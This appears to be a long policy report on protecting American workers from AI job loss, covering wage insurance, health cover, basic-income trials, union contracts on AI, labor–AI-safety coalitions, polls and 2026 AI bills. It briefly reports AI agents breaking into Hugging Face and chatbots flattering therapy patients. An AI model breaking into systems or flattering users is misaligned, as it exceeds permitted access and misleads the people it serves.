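The next job often pays less. Wage insurance covers part of the difference, and the United States ran a small version for workers aged 50 and over who had lost jobs to trade. If the claims processor were old enough and took a job at $700 a week, a program like that would pay her half of the $300 a week she had lost, up to $10,000 over two years.

*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), by Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive, compared workers who were just over 50 when they lost their jobs, and so could qualify for the program, with workers who were just under. Those who qualified found work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. The researchers concluded that the program paid for itself through extra taxes and lower benefit payments. A randomized Canadian trial in the 1990s, which covered 75% of the wage loss, had much weaker results.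 Wage insurance only helps workers who can find another job.

#### Health cover

A laid-off American can usually stay on her employer's health plan for 18 months if she pays the whole premium. The average family premium was about $27,000 in 2025, according to the health research group KFF. That is over $500 a week, more than two-thirds of the claims processor's benefit even under Wyden's bill.

Stocktwits' *AI Tax Coming* reports that Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii plans to use a tax on AI revenue to pay for displaced workers' health coverage while they retrain. Elizabeth Warren wants AI taxes to help fund universal health care, so that workers who lose their jobs aren't "bankrupted by a visit to the doctor" (quoted in Common Dreams). Universal care costs far more than covering displaced workers during retraining. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2020 that a single public insurer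 would add $1.5 to $3.0 trillion to federal health spending in 2030, most of which would replace premiums and bills that people and employers already pay.

The best trial was in Oregon, which used a lottery in 2008 to choose which low-income adults could apply for Medicaid, the public insurance program. After about two years, coverage had cut the rate of depression by 9 percentage points and nearly eliminated ruinous medical bills, but it had not clearly improved blood pressure, cholesterol or blood sugar. For someone who has just lost her income, protection from those bills may be the most important benefit.

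### Guaranteed income

A guaranteed income would pay everyone whether or not they had worked, so nobody would have to prove that AI had taken their job. Elon Musk wants a "universal HIGH INCOME" paid by the federal government, and Amodei has written that taxes on AI companies could fund a basic income, according to Quartz (2026).

Paying $1,000 a month to each of about 270 million adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year, nearly a tenth of GDP. Sanders's fund would cover about a ninth of that. Amodei's 3% tax would cover all of it only if AI revenue reached $108 trillion, more than three times the whole American economy. He didn't offer the tax as a way to fund a full basic income, but it would fall far short of funding the universal payments the industry talks about. Congress could recover much of the gross cost by raising income taxes on people who still had good jobs.

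One of the largest American trials was partly Altman's idea, and he helped pay for it. Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues gave 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and gave a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. They assigned people to the two groups at random. Those who got $1,000 worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group and spent more time on leisure. Some of them were choosier about jobs, but on average they didn't end up in better ones.

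The money neither made people give up work nor advanced their careers. The trial also took place in an economy with plenty of jobs, where the $1,000 a month came on top of other income, whereas the claims processor would have lost more than $4,000 a month.

### How Congress could tell that the net was adequate

Sanders's bill leaves this judgment to a vote. Congress could instead write numbers into the law, and the failures of earlier programs suggest which ones. It could require that:

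- at least 90% of people who lose a job and apply for help get their first payment within a month;
- their income over the next year, including benefits, is at least 75% of what they earned before;
- none of them goes without health cover;
- after four years, they earn at least 90% as much as similar workers who kept their jobs.

The thresholds are only illustrations, and a higher one would cost more. A test that counts only applicants would miss the main failure of retraining after NAFTA, which was that very few displaced workers applied. Congress should also check how many eligible people never apply. It should look at each county, occupation and age group separately, because the national average did not show what happened to the mill towns.

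The government would need better records to provide an adequate safety net. The bipartisan AI Workforce PREPARE Act would improve federal tracking of layoffs in which AI is a substantial factor, and a House bill would require large employers to report them, according to Osmonbekov.

Results like these take years to collect, and nobody can observe how well a net works under mass displacement before it happens. A moratorium that had to wait for such results would last at least four years. Congress could move faster by copying the Federal Reserve's stress tests, in which banks have to show that they could survive a hypothetical severe recession. It could ask the Congressional Budget Office whether the net could still pay benefits if unemployment rose to 10%, the low end of Amodei's forecast. About 10 million more people would then be out of work, and paying each of them $750 a week for a year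 would cost $390 billion. A 3% tax would raise that much only if AI revenue reached $13 trillion, so Casar's tax would pass this test only if its rate were much higher in a crisis. Sanders's fund would come close if it could pay out $350 billion and gave all of it to the unemployed, but he has promised that money to everyone.

A stress test based on layoffs would also miss the people AI seems to have hurt most so far. A 23-year-old who can't find a first job has no previous wage to replace and no employer to report her to the government. Congress would have to count people like her separately, for example by checking whether new graduates find work as quickly as they did before 2022. It would also have to decide what to pay them if they don't.

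## Whether organizing and contracts can protect workers

A union with enough bargaining power can get an employer to accept limits on AI in its contract, without waiting for Congress to pass a safety net or a moratorium. But most American workers have no union. In April 2026, Sara Nelson of the flight attendants' union launched a fund to help more of them form one.

### The Union Now rally

The fund, Union Now, began with a rally at Terminal 5 in Manhattan on 12 April, four days before the press conference on Capitol Hill. Nelson hosted it, and Sanders and New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, were the main speakers. Common Dreams (2026) described the event as the launch of a movement to "expand worker power across the country". Headlines about a "Worker Power" movement refer to this launch, not to a separate organization.

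Mamdani told the crowd that "AI and robots are coming for human jobs", and also warned of eroding worker protections and companies that live off exploitation. Sanders said the worst was yet to come. He repeated his warnings about Elon Musk's robots and Jeff Bezos's factory plans, according to a Guardian report that Ubirata Online reposted. Nelson's reported remarks were about money rather than AI. She said that too often "the boss has all the power to starve workers during a fight."

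After the rally, Fuller asked Sanders in a Rolling Stone interview, *Can America’s Working Class Organize Before AI Crushes It?*, whether job losses were inevitable. Sanders replied that the struggle was over who benefits, and that he would welcome robots if they cut the working week from 40 hours to 20 with no loss of pay. He also mentioned that he would hold an event on AI with labor leaders that Thursday, the April press conference.

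### How the fund works

Many unions keep a strike fund for their members, but people still trying to form a union usually have no such fund. Union Now would give them money directly. Wimbish, who interviewed Nelson for the American Prospect, wrote that it would top up the income of workers who give up a second job to organize. It would also support people whose employers illegally fire them for organizing, until they win their case or find other work. Wimbish noted that employers routinely fire organizers illegally because the law imposes no serious penalty. Nelson also wants to support strikes, including those for a first contract.

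The first two uses are much cheaper than the third. Paying 100 organizers $300 a week each would cost Union Now about $1.6 million a year. Paying every Delta Air Lines flight attendant $500 a week during a strike would cost $15.5 million a week. A new charity could plausibly raise the first sum from small donors, but it would need large unions' support to raise the second. In the 1930s, the mineworkers' and clothing workers' unions paid for most of the drives that organized the car and steel industries. A spokesman told Wimbish that several unions had expressed interest in contributing to Union Now.

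In April Nelson planned to spend four to six weeks raising money before distributing it, and named Amazon, Delta and Starbucks as early targets. She had not finalized any grants. An editor at the blog Naked Capitalism, introducing a repost of Brett Wilkins's (2026) report on the rally, looked for details of the plans and wondered whether the launch was "a one-off feel-good event". People's World's *Weingarten, AFA’s Nelson, plus Sanders and Mamdani, help launch pro-union non-profit* reported that nobody at the rally said where the start-up money came from.

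Union Now doesn't appear to have published what it has raised or paid out since then, so there is no way to judge whether it works. Employers' advisers took the fund seriously at first. LRI Online's *Big Labor’s New Strike Fund Is Open for Business* (2026) told companies in retail, food service and aviation to check how vulnerable they were to organizing before the fund became established. The article also predicted that workers might never receive the money, but offered no evidence.

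### The Delta campaign

Delta is the most important early test, and Nelson has a personal stake in it because her union is running the campaign. A fund that collects money for workers everywhere will have to show that it doesn't favor members of its founder's union. Nelson was considering having a council of workers approve the grants, which would help.

The Association of Flight Attendants began its drive at Delta in November 2022 and hopes to represent 31,000 people, according to Bartolomeo in *Flight attendants president asks for help in tough campaign at Delta*. Under airline labor law, the union needs signed cards from at least half of the workers, or about 15,500 people, before a federal board will hold a vote. The union lost a vote in 2010 by about 300 out of roughly 20,000 flight attendants, according to Truthout's *Delta Announces It Will Pay Flight Attendants During Boarding Amid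 Union Push*.

In September 2026 two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Ed Markey, urged Delta's chief executive to stay neutral in the union campaign. Warren (2026) said she had received reports that the company threatened pay and benefits and encouraged new workers to report colleagues who mentioned a union. The union was still collecting cards that month, and the campaign remained open in November.

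Guenthner (2026), in *Feds should not control what flight attendants can hear from Delta*, argues for staying nonunion. He writes that Delta's flight attendants already get industry-leading pay, regular raises, and profit-sharing checks much bigger than those of unionized crews elsewhere. Profit sharing is relevant to AI because staff would get some of the gain if AI made Delta richer. But without a contract, the company can change the formula when it likes. Pressure from organizers may also have helped to raise pay. In April 2022, after a union push had begun but before its November launch, Delta announced that it would start paying flight attendants for boarding time.

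### Few members and slow first contracts

Only about 10% of American workers belong to a union, compared with a third of private-sector workers at the peak in the 1950s. Union contracts cover slightly more people, since some workers are covered without joining. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) put the number covered at 16.5 million in 2025, or 11.2% of the workforce. That was the highest number in 16 years, but about 130 million workers still had no union contract.

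Union coverage is lowest in some of the jobs where AI is most capable. It is 4.4% in computer occupations and 1.1% in finance, compared with about 36% in education and libraries. A contract could in principle help the young programmers employers have stopped hiring, but hardly any software companies have a union to negotiate one. Axios quotes an engineer who sees a "large groundswell" of organizing among tech workers now that good performance no longer protects them from layoffs.

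Winning a union vote gives workers only the right to bargain. Bloomberg Law calculated in 2022 that a new union took 465 days on average to reach its first contract. Starbucks baristas were on strike for a first contract in December 2025, nearly four years after the first store unionized. Weingarten said at the rally that the AFT had no first contract for 76 of the 283 groups of workers it had organized since 2022, even though it often bargains with public employers.

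These delays are worse when the subject is AI. If the cost of a given level of AI performance keeps falling 13-fold a year, it will fall about 26-fold in 465 days, so the technology may be very different by the time the union signs a contract. A clause that requires negotiation before each new tool is introduced will stay useful longer than one that bans a particular program.

Congress could shorten the wait. By late May 2026 a majority of the House had signed a petition to force a vote on the Faster Labor Contracts Act, according to OnLabor. The bill would send a union and an employer to mediation and then to binding arbitration if they couldn't agree within a few months. A faster contract would make a union drive much more valuable to workers who fear AI will soon affect their jobs.

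### The Hollywood contracts

Screenwriters and actors won the best-known limits on AI. The writers struck for 148 days in 2023, according to DLA Piper (2023), and got four main terms:

- A studio can't treat AI as a writer or use its output to reduce a writer's credit or pay.
- A studio can't make a writer use AI.
- A writer may use AI if the studio agrees.
- A studio must tell a writer if any material it hands over came from AI.

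If a studio generates a detective script with AI and hires a writer to improve it, the contract requires the studio to treat her as the script's first writer. Without the first term, the studio could pay her the lower rate for a rewrite and deny her full credit. The contract therefore removes much of the financial reason to begin with an AI draft. But it didn't ban AI, and Showbiz411's headline *A.I. Banned* was an exaggeration. The contract also left open whether studios could train AI on writers' scripts. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) reserved the right to object but didn't win a prohibition.

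The 2026 contract keeps all the 2023 AI protections and adds one new duty for the companies, according to WGA's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ*. That duty is probably to give advance notice when they want to license writers' work to train AI. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026) lists such notice among the terms that writers and journalists have won. Notice gives the Guild time to object or ask for money, but doesn't let it block the license.

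The writers had priorities other than AI in 2026. When members ratified the deal in April by 4,282 votes to 456, the union's president stressed the rescue of its health fund while the industry was shrinking (WGA, 2026). A union has limited bargaining power, and members worried about medical bills may not want to use it on AI.

In their 2023 contract, actors won the right to refuse, and to be paid if they agree, when a studio wants to scan them and have the digital replica perform a scene. That right doesn't give much protection to an actor who needs the job and expects to lose it by refusing. It also doesn't cover "synthetic performers", which are characters that AI creates without copying any particular person. For those, the contract required the studio to notify the union and bargain.

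The actors' 2026 contract goes further. Producers can use a synthetic performer only if it brings "significant additional value" compared with a live actor or that actor's digital replica, according to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, expects this to limit synthetic performers to a few unusual cases. If the two sides disagree, an arbitrator decides, and the damages can exceed what a human actor would have earned for the part, according to The Executive Brief's *SAG-AFTRA ratifies contract with 91.42% approval*. Without that provision, a studio that broke the rule would owe at most the wage it had tried to save.

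The phrase "significant additional value" could weaken the clause, because a producer might argue that an AI performer provides it by never tiring or aging. The test will also get easier to pass as AI improves, so the clause will protect actors less over time. Both contracts run for four years instead of the usual three, so neither union is due to renegotiate its terms until 2030. Of the actors who voted, 91.4% approved the deal, but turnout was only 19.3%.

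### Hospitals, docks and car plants

Unions in other industries have won clauses of different strengths:

| Workers | What the contract requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas casino staff | Employers must give notice before they bring in new technology | Notice alone doesn't stop the employer from going ahead |
| Video game workers at ZeniMax, which Microsoft owns | AI must support workers and not replace them, and management must negotiate before using new tools | Management might shrink the staff by not filling vacancies |
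| Nurses under contracts that National Nurses United describes | Hospitals can't use AI to replace or deskill clinical judgment | A hospital might still use AI to decide how many nurses to schedule |
| East and Gulf Coast dockworkers | Ports can't use fully automated equipment | A person in an office could supervise several machines |

Winning contract terms on AI can take a long strike. Nurses in New York City ended a monthlong strike in February 2026 with a 12% raise and "AI safeguards", according to an Associated Press headline in Fortune. A strike of that length is hard on nurses and patients, and only some unions could sustain one.

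Dockworkers on the West Coast made a different bargain in 1960. Their leader, Harry Bridges, accepted machines in exchange for a share of the gains, which he called "a piece of the machine". A pension fund let some workers retire early, and those who stayed got job security and higher wages, according to Fortune (2023). This was about as good a deal as any group of workers has made over automation, but it protected the people who already had the jobs and did nothing for a dockworker's son who would have joined the trade ten years later. AI seems to be hurting young people in much the same way, because employers are leaving jobs unfilled, and clauses against layoffs do little to prevent that.

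Starting in 1984, the UAW's contracts with General Motors and Ford created a "jobs bank" that kept workers on the payroll after new technology made them redundant. The companies abandoned it in 2009, when GM and Chrysler were heading for bankruptcy. Their nonunion rivals had never had this expense. A contract binds only the employer that signs it, so nonunion competitors can still undercut that employer.

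A union with a contract can enforce its terms without waiting for a regulator. Politico introduced AI reporting tools without its journalists' permission, and the tools made mistakes. Their union took management to arbitration, and Politico dismantled the tools. The journalists' union, the NewsGuild, has 85 to 90 contracts with explicit AI terms, its president told Axios. Employers want clauses that leave decisions about technology to management. An employers' lawyer told Bloomberg Government that even under those clauses, companies have to give notice and discuss the effects on workers.

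Nelson's union recently bargained over AI with Spirit Airlines, which had gone out of business and whose data Google wanted to buy. The union and several allies objected in bankruptcy court, then withdrew their objections in November 2026 after winning privacy protections, according to the Association of Flight Attendants-CWA's *AFA Wins Data Privacy Protections for Former Spirit Flight Attendants* (2026). The court approved the sale, which included employee data for training AI, OnLabor reported.

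### Robotaxis

Robotaxis show why some unions need a law even if they are good at bargaining. Axios reported in April that labor's opposition to AI was particularly strong on robotaxis. A robotaxi company has no drivers for the Teamsters to represent, and the people who lose fares to it mostly drive for Uber, Lyft or a taxi firm.

The Teamsters have asked states and cities to require a human operator in autonomous vehicles. Such a rule might not protect drivers' pay, because a company could argue that someone who only watches the car deserves less than someone who drives it. The rule would also remove most of the reason to run robotaxis, because companies would have to pay for both the technology and the operator. If driverless cars turn out to be safer than human drivers, passengers would lose that benefit unless companies ran them anyway.

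California's legislature passed similar rules for heavy trucks in 2023 and 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both bills. In 2025, Boston city councilors proposed requiring human operators for autonomous vehicles.

Rideshare drivers in Massachusetts are also trying collective bargaining. In May 2026 they became the first in the country to unionize, according to OnLabor. They could ask Uber not to offer robotaxis in the state. But a contract with Uber would not bind Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, which sells rides through its own app.

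### "Contract by contract, court by court"

Randi Weingarten repeated her objection to piecemeal bargaining in an interview with Bloomberg Government: "in the absence of law, you're doing it contract by contract, court by court." She asked how anyone could make sure that workers got the benefits of AI and were safe from its harms when only about 10% of them were in unions. She still expected unions to bargain over AI, and told Education Week that it would come up in "virtually every contract negotiation" in 2026.

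Several labor scholars think the law will eventually change through union contracts. Anne Lofaso of the University of Cincinnati told Bloomberg Government that terms won in bargaining create political pressure to extend them to everyone else. Robert Bruno of the University of Illinois said that change usually has to start in workplaces before it reaches state or federal policy. A working contract gives legislators evidence that an industry can operate under a rule. In his AI framework, President Trump already asks Congress for an equivalent of the actors' consent rule, which would protect people from unauthorized digital replicas of their voice or likeness. But the framework includes no protection against being fired by an algorithm, which unions are also bargaining over.

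Organizing the whole workforce first would take too long. Unions would have to win contracts for about 1.5 million more people to raise the share of workers with union representation by one percentage point. That is equivalent to organizing 47 groups as large as Delta's flight attendants, and the union drive at Delta is already four years old. The Economic Policy Institute estimates that 60 million workers would like to join a union. If all of them did, contracts would cover about half of the workforce, and the other half would still need a law to protect them.

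Nelson's members already benefit from a rule of that kind. Federal safety regulations require at least one flight attendant for every 50 seats on a passenger jet. An airline that wanted to replace some of its cabin crew with machines would have to get the regulation changed first, whether or not it had a union. So a flight attendant at Delta has the same protection on the number of crew members as one at a unionized airline.

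## Whether labor and AI-risk advocates can act together

Most workers would need a law to protect them from AI, and unions are too small to get one through Congress by themselves. AI-risk advocates also want a law, and there are far fewer of them. The two groups could help each other, although they fear different things.

In spring 2026, Kai Williams wrote in the Understanding AI article on Sanders's plan that a movement against the AI industry "could be a political juggernaut", since it could draw on unions, parents worried about chatbots, neighbors of planned data centers and people who fear extinction. In an NBC survey that Williams cited, 46% of Americans had a negative impression of AI and 26% a positive one. But the groups in such a movement disagree about what the danger is and what to do about it, and someone who has kept a data center out of their town may not care much about the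 movement's other goals. Williams thought it more likely that the industry would keep growing.

### Where they clash

Many people in the labor movement see AI as "the latest iteration in automation or surveillance technology", the labor writer Brian Merchant told Williams. On that view, managers are already using AI in ways that endanger workers. Some on the left also suspect that talk of extinction is advertising, and that tech companies exaggerate how fast AI is improving. AI-risk advocates are frightened because it is improving fast, so the two sides disagree about facts as well as priorities. If AI were mostly hype, there would be little reason to pause it, though workers would still need protection from employers who believed the hype. The July break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents has made AI's abilities harder to dismiss, but it doesn't show that extinction matters more than layoffs.

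Merchant also doubted that the head of the AFL-CIO could give "a clear answer" about what the federation wants from AI policy. That was a little unfair even then, because the AFL-CIO had published its principles months earlier, and its June resolution later added plenty of detail. But the federation has no single, simple demand like "Pause AI", which fits on a placard and lets allies easily tell whether a politician supports it. A list that runs from copyright to bargaining rights is much harder for outsiders to campaign on.

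The left has put off some safety activists in turn. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who thinks AI could wipe out humanity, went to a protest in Britain on 28 February that the activist group Pause AI organized with a left-leaning group called Pull the Plug. He wrote that most of the speeches were "frankly dumb" and that the mood was "generic lefty anti-big-tech". He complained that the other side hadn't made any effort to work with him, though he wasn't against working with people he disagreed with.

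Water is another source of tension. Press reports cite it more often than any other reason for local opposition to data centers, and almost two-thirds of the speakers at the big meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, mentioned it. Some AI safety advocates think the concern is greatly exaggerated, and Williams agrees, since data centers use little water compared with farms or factories. Advocates will annoy residents if they say so at a town meeting, but if they keep quiet, they let people rely on a weak argument instead of a better one.

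### Rival candidates

The two camps have also backed opposing candidates in Democratic primaries. In North Carolina's fourth district, Sanders endorsed Nida Allam against the sitting representative, Valerie Foushee. A super PAC (a political group that can raise and spend unlimited money) led by the AI safety advocate Brad Carson supported Foushee, who won narrowly in March. In San Francisco, state senator Scott Wiener was running for Nancy Pelosi's House seat against Saikat Chakrabarti, Ocasio-Cortez's former chief of staff. Wiener wrote SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

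These contests are weak evidence of a split over AI, because voters and donors choose candidates for many other reasons. A group that wants safety laws may prefer a sitting member of Congress who will work on them. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, endorsed SB 1047, which is evidence against a split.

Both camps face heavy election spending by the AI industry, as a third primary showed. Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember who made AI safety the center of his campaign for Congress, lost in June. Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports the AI industry, had spent roughly $8 million trying to beat him, according to Straight Arrow News' *Populists on the left and right see AI as a threat*. Representative Greg Casar, Sanders's partner on the superintelligence bill, said many consultants were telling their clients not to "touch the issue at all" in case the industry spent millions against them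 too. Unions have members who knock on doors, and canvassing is one of the few ways a campaign can make up for being outspent.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

On 4 March 2026, six weeks before Sanders's press conference with the unions, a coalition of unions, faith groups, progressives and conservatives published the Pro-Human AI Declaration, the first broad attempt at an alliance. The Future of Life Institute, the AI-risk group that Max Tegmark chairs, coordinated the declaration. In 2023 the institute had called for a six-month pause on training the most advanced models.

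The declaration has 34 principles under five headings, by the count in AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). They cover human control of AI, the danger of too much power in a few hands, the protection of human experience, personal freedom and the companies' responsibility for harm. Its more specific demands include:

- no legal personhood for AI systems;
- mandatory labels on content that AI generates;
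- criminal liability for technology executives whose products cause serious harm.

The AFT and SAG-AFTRA signed. So did President Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

Such different people could agree to these three demands because labels would help an actor who competes with synthetic performers, and the threat of prison might make executives more careful with dangerous models. But none of the three would stop an insurer from replacing its claims processors or make a union choose between its members in construction and its members in hospitals. Tegmark did put the case in terms that unions could use, telling AFP that the companies were in a "race to replace" and that superintelligence could by definition take every human job. The institute was also spending $8 million on advertisements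 in five states where, it said, people were already feeling AI's economic effects.

### Sanders and Bannon on one stage

The institute held a much bigger event, the "Pro-Human Assembly", in Washington on 15 September. It was meant to get Congress to act faster, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). Besides Sanders and Bannon, the announced speakers included Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, Casar, Bores, a Catholic archbishop, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt and a mother whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot. The program also included several labor leaders, among them Randi Weingarten of the AFT.

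Weingarten still did not support a pause. She told Curi (2026), in *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI*, that she wanted politicians to promise to make safety "as important as innovation". As an example of progress, she cited an agreement in which Microsoft promised teachers' unions not to train AI on students' data. This is close to what she had asked for in April. She could share a platform with people who want to stop AI development because nobody made her endorse their demand. She had likewise appeared beside Sanders without endorsing his moratorium.

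Sanders told the assembly that regulating AI was "as American as apple pie" and that Congress had been asleep under both parties. Bannon, who spoke next, said Americans would not be "supplicants to the oligarchs anymore." Curi (2026) reported in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that they agreed about the companies but disagreed about China. Sanders wants Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wants to "quarantine" the whole industry from the Chinese Communist Party and keep all American chips from China.

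Sanders and Bannon are closer on chip exports than they sound. Sanders's data center bill would also ban exports of AI hardware to China until China passed comparable laws, while Bannon wants China cut off whatever it does. They could support the same export bill for a year or two and then disagree about how to use it in negotiations.

They also agree that new AI models should need approval. In May, Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies signed a letter asking the president to require testing and government approval of the most powerful AI systems before release. Sanders's data center bill also calls for review and approval of AI products. But Casar wants Congress to write the limits and pay for regulators to enforce them, while Bannon would work through the president, Straight Arrow News noted.

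#### The objection from the left

Some socialists think Sanders and the unions shouldn't have taken part. The World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026) attacked Sanders, Weingarten and the AFL-CIO's Liz Shuler for appearing with Bannon and with Amy Kremer, who helped organize the Trump rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. It argued that the three were making the far right respectable and leading workers' anger into a dead end. It also complained that the Future of Life Institute took its money from the same billionaires the speakers denounced, including $10 million from Elon Musk in 2015.

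The site is hostile to Sanders and to union leaders in general, so its verdict was predictable. A Spitfire News writer raised a more practical version of the same worry after attending a New York meeting of Humans First, the group behind the May letter. Its organizers included longtime leftists and Joe Allen, a Trump voter who used to appear on Bannon's podcast. The writer liked the people there but noted that the Trump administration, or governors such as Ron DeSantis of Florida, would probably enforce whatever laws the group won. For instance, nearly everyone there said they were worried about mass surveillance, yet the group supports a Florida bill on children's use of chatbots that would probably require adults to prove their age too.

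Humans First's origins don't ease the suspicion of hype. An organizer said the Center for AI Safety, known for warning that AI could cause human extinction, had incubated the group. Critics had earlier told Politico that the center and similar groups were a "smokescreen" for big AI companies, an accusation the groups denied. People at the meeting mostly talked about things other than extinction. An engineering student worried about entry-level jobs, and a therapist described patients taking their problems to chatbots that flattered them.

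### What the public wants

Ordinary Americans seem less divided than the activists. The best poll is from the AP-NORC Center, which interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Linley Sanders, 2026). Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on both. Only about half considered technological innovation that important, and slightly fewer said so of competition with China, although opponents of a pause use both as arguments.

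People don't have to give anything up to tell a pollster that workers matter, so these figures are weak evidence of whether they would accept slower growth or a higher price for AI. Some are clearly thinking of their own jobs. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, told the reporters he could picture "a train of self-driving trucks 24/7" on the interstate.

On the speed of AI and on data centers, other polls from 2026 point the same way:

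- **The pace of AI.** In the AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it too slow. The first group included 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, according to Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. A poll of voters earlier in September put "too fast" at half, as Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported.
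- **Superintelligence.** Over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, according to Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, on 30 October.
- **Data centers.** In a Fox News poll from the summer, 70% of voters opposed building an AI data center in their own community. A Reuters/Ipsos poll published on Election Day, 3 November, asked about limits on construction. For 42% of registered voters these were very important or the most important issue, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Where the candidates stand on AI*.
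- **The environment.** In a survey that AP-NORC ran with the University of Chicago, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier. Cappelletti reported the figures in September.

None of these poll questions was about either of Sanders's demands. A person can think AI is moving too fast but want safety tests rather than a halt, and many people who don't want a data center next door would accept one in the next state. The polls do show that wanting to slow AI down isn't an eccentric position for a politician. They also show an opening for such a politician, since 39% of respondents told AP-NORC that neither party would handle AI better, while 23% chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans.

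### The presidential hopefuls

In August, Axios surveyed nearly 20 possible Democratic candidates for 2028, and none embraced Sanders's call to halt AI. Those who didn't reply included Kamala Harris, Gavin Newsom and Pete Buttigieg.

Even Sanders's closest allies did not endorse the wider call to pause AI itself. Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff said the congresswoman was leading the House bill for a data center moratorium, but declined to comment on halting the technology. Ro Khanna, who by then favored pausing data center construction in three states, talked instead about the pope's teaching on AI.

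But almost nobody criticized Sanders either, which suggests that the candidates were unsure of the politics rather than convinced he was wrong. Several took more limited positions on data centers. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona said there should be none in communities that don't want them, and Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois had revoked tax breaks for data centers. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, thought candidates might be waiting for the midterm results. He also warned that Vice President JD Vance could back a moratorium before the Democrats did.

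There is little sign that labor and AI-risk advocates can act together. When AI company leaders asked for a slowdown in September, Vance said their calls for oversight felt like a "Trojan horse", because he suspects big companies of wanting rules that would shut out smaller ones. He has also said that AI "will never replace human beings", according to Stokel-Walker. Many labor writers share his suspicion of the companies, but their main concern is that AI will replace workers.

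By late September, two Democratic governors had begun to act on AI. Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate it, and Gavin Newsom of California ordered faster work on a state law that provides for independent oversight of AI companies. Both measures are closer to what the AFT wants than to a pause.

### Congress in December 2026

Neither of Sanders's bills is close to becoming law. The data center bill had not left committee by the end of August, though House Democrats campaigned for it again in November. One professional forecaster gave it a "less than zero" chance, Williams reported. The superintelligence bill had no better prospects in a Republican Congress. In September, Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium because, he said, "China will overlap us". Both bills will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January, so Sanders and his partners will have to introduce them again.

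The Democrats will then control both chambers, and Sanders, as the senior Democratic-aligned member of the Senate's labor committee, would normally become its chair. He could then hold hearings on job displacement and have AI executives face displaced workers. He still could not override a Trump veto without two-thirds of each chamber.

The superintelligence ban divides AI-risk advocates as well. Several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for it but that "a more measured approach" was necessary. The supporters Cappelletti described were AI company employees and other experts, not unions. Yet the AFL-CIO would find this bill easier to support than the data center bill, because electricians could keep building data centers.

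Eleven other AI bills got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In October, Hashim and Irwin reported that some Democrats feared Republicans would push through their own bill between the election and January (2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists three proposals that stood out by 4 December, and neither of Sanders's bills is among them. Each of the three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones.

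| Bill | Who would test the models | Strongest power | Main weakness for AI-risk advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures start after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent organizations | No release without approval | No comparable limit on the pace of development |
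| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan, revised) | Independent organizations | Government can block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |

#### What AI-risk advocates would get

On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other safety and consumer organizations sent the Senate a letter with their minimum terms (ARI, 2026). They asked for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent testing, and freedom for states to go further. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to meeting all three terms, while the FRONTIER Act does not meet the first.

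None of the bills contains the ban or the automatic pause that Sanders wants. The SAFE AI Act could produce something like a pause, because the regulator could set a very low limit on how fast capabilities grow. The regulator could also require human oversight of AI research, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it forbid companies from fully automating that research. But all of this depends on the regulator choosing to act, and with AI improving as quickly as it did in 2026, a wait of 18 months could make the power useless by the time it arrives. Under Sanders's bill, development stops first and the regulator has to decide when it may start again.

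#### What workers would get

Workers would get much less from the three bills. The description of them includes nothing on layoffs, workplace monitoring or income for people who lose their jobs. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models do unintended things that harm other people. An office worker whose employer dismisses her on a model's advice probably couldn't use that provision, because the model would have done what the employer wanted.

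If the AI Futures Project's estimates are right, making companies wait two to three months before using each new model in their own research would delay the automation of most office work by several months. The SAFE AI Act might allow such a rule, so a union whose members want more time to bargain has a reason to care about a part of the bill that isn't about employment.

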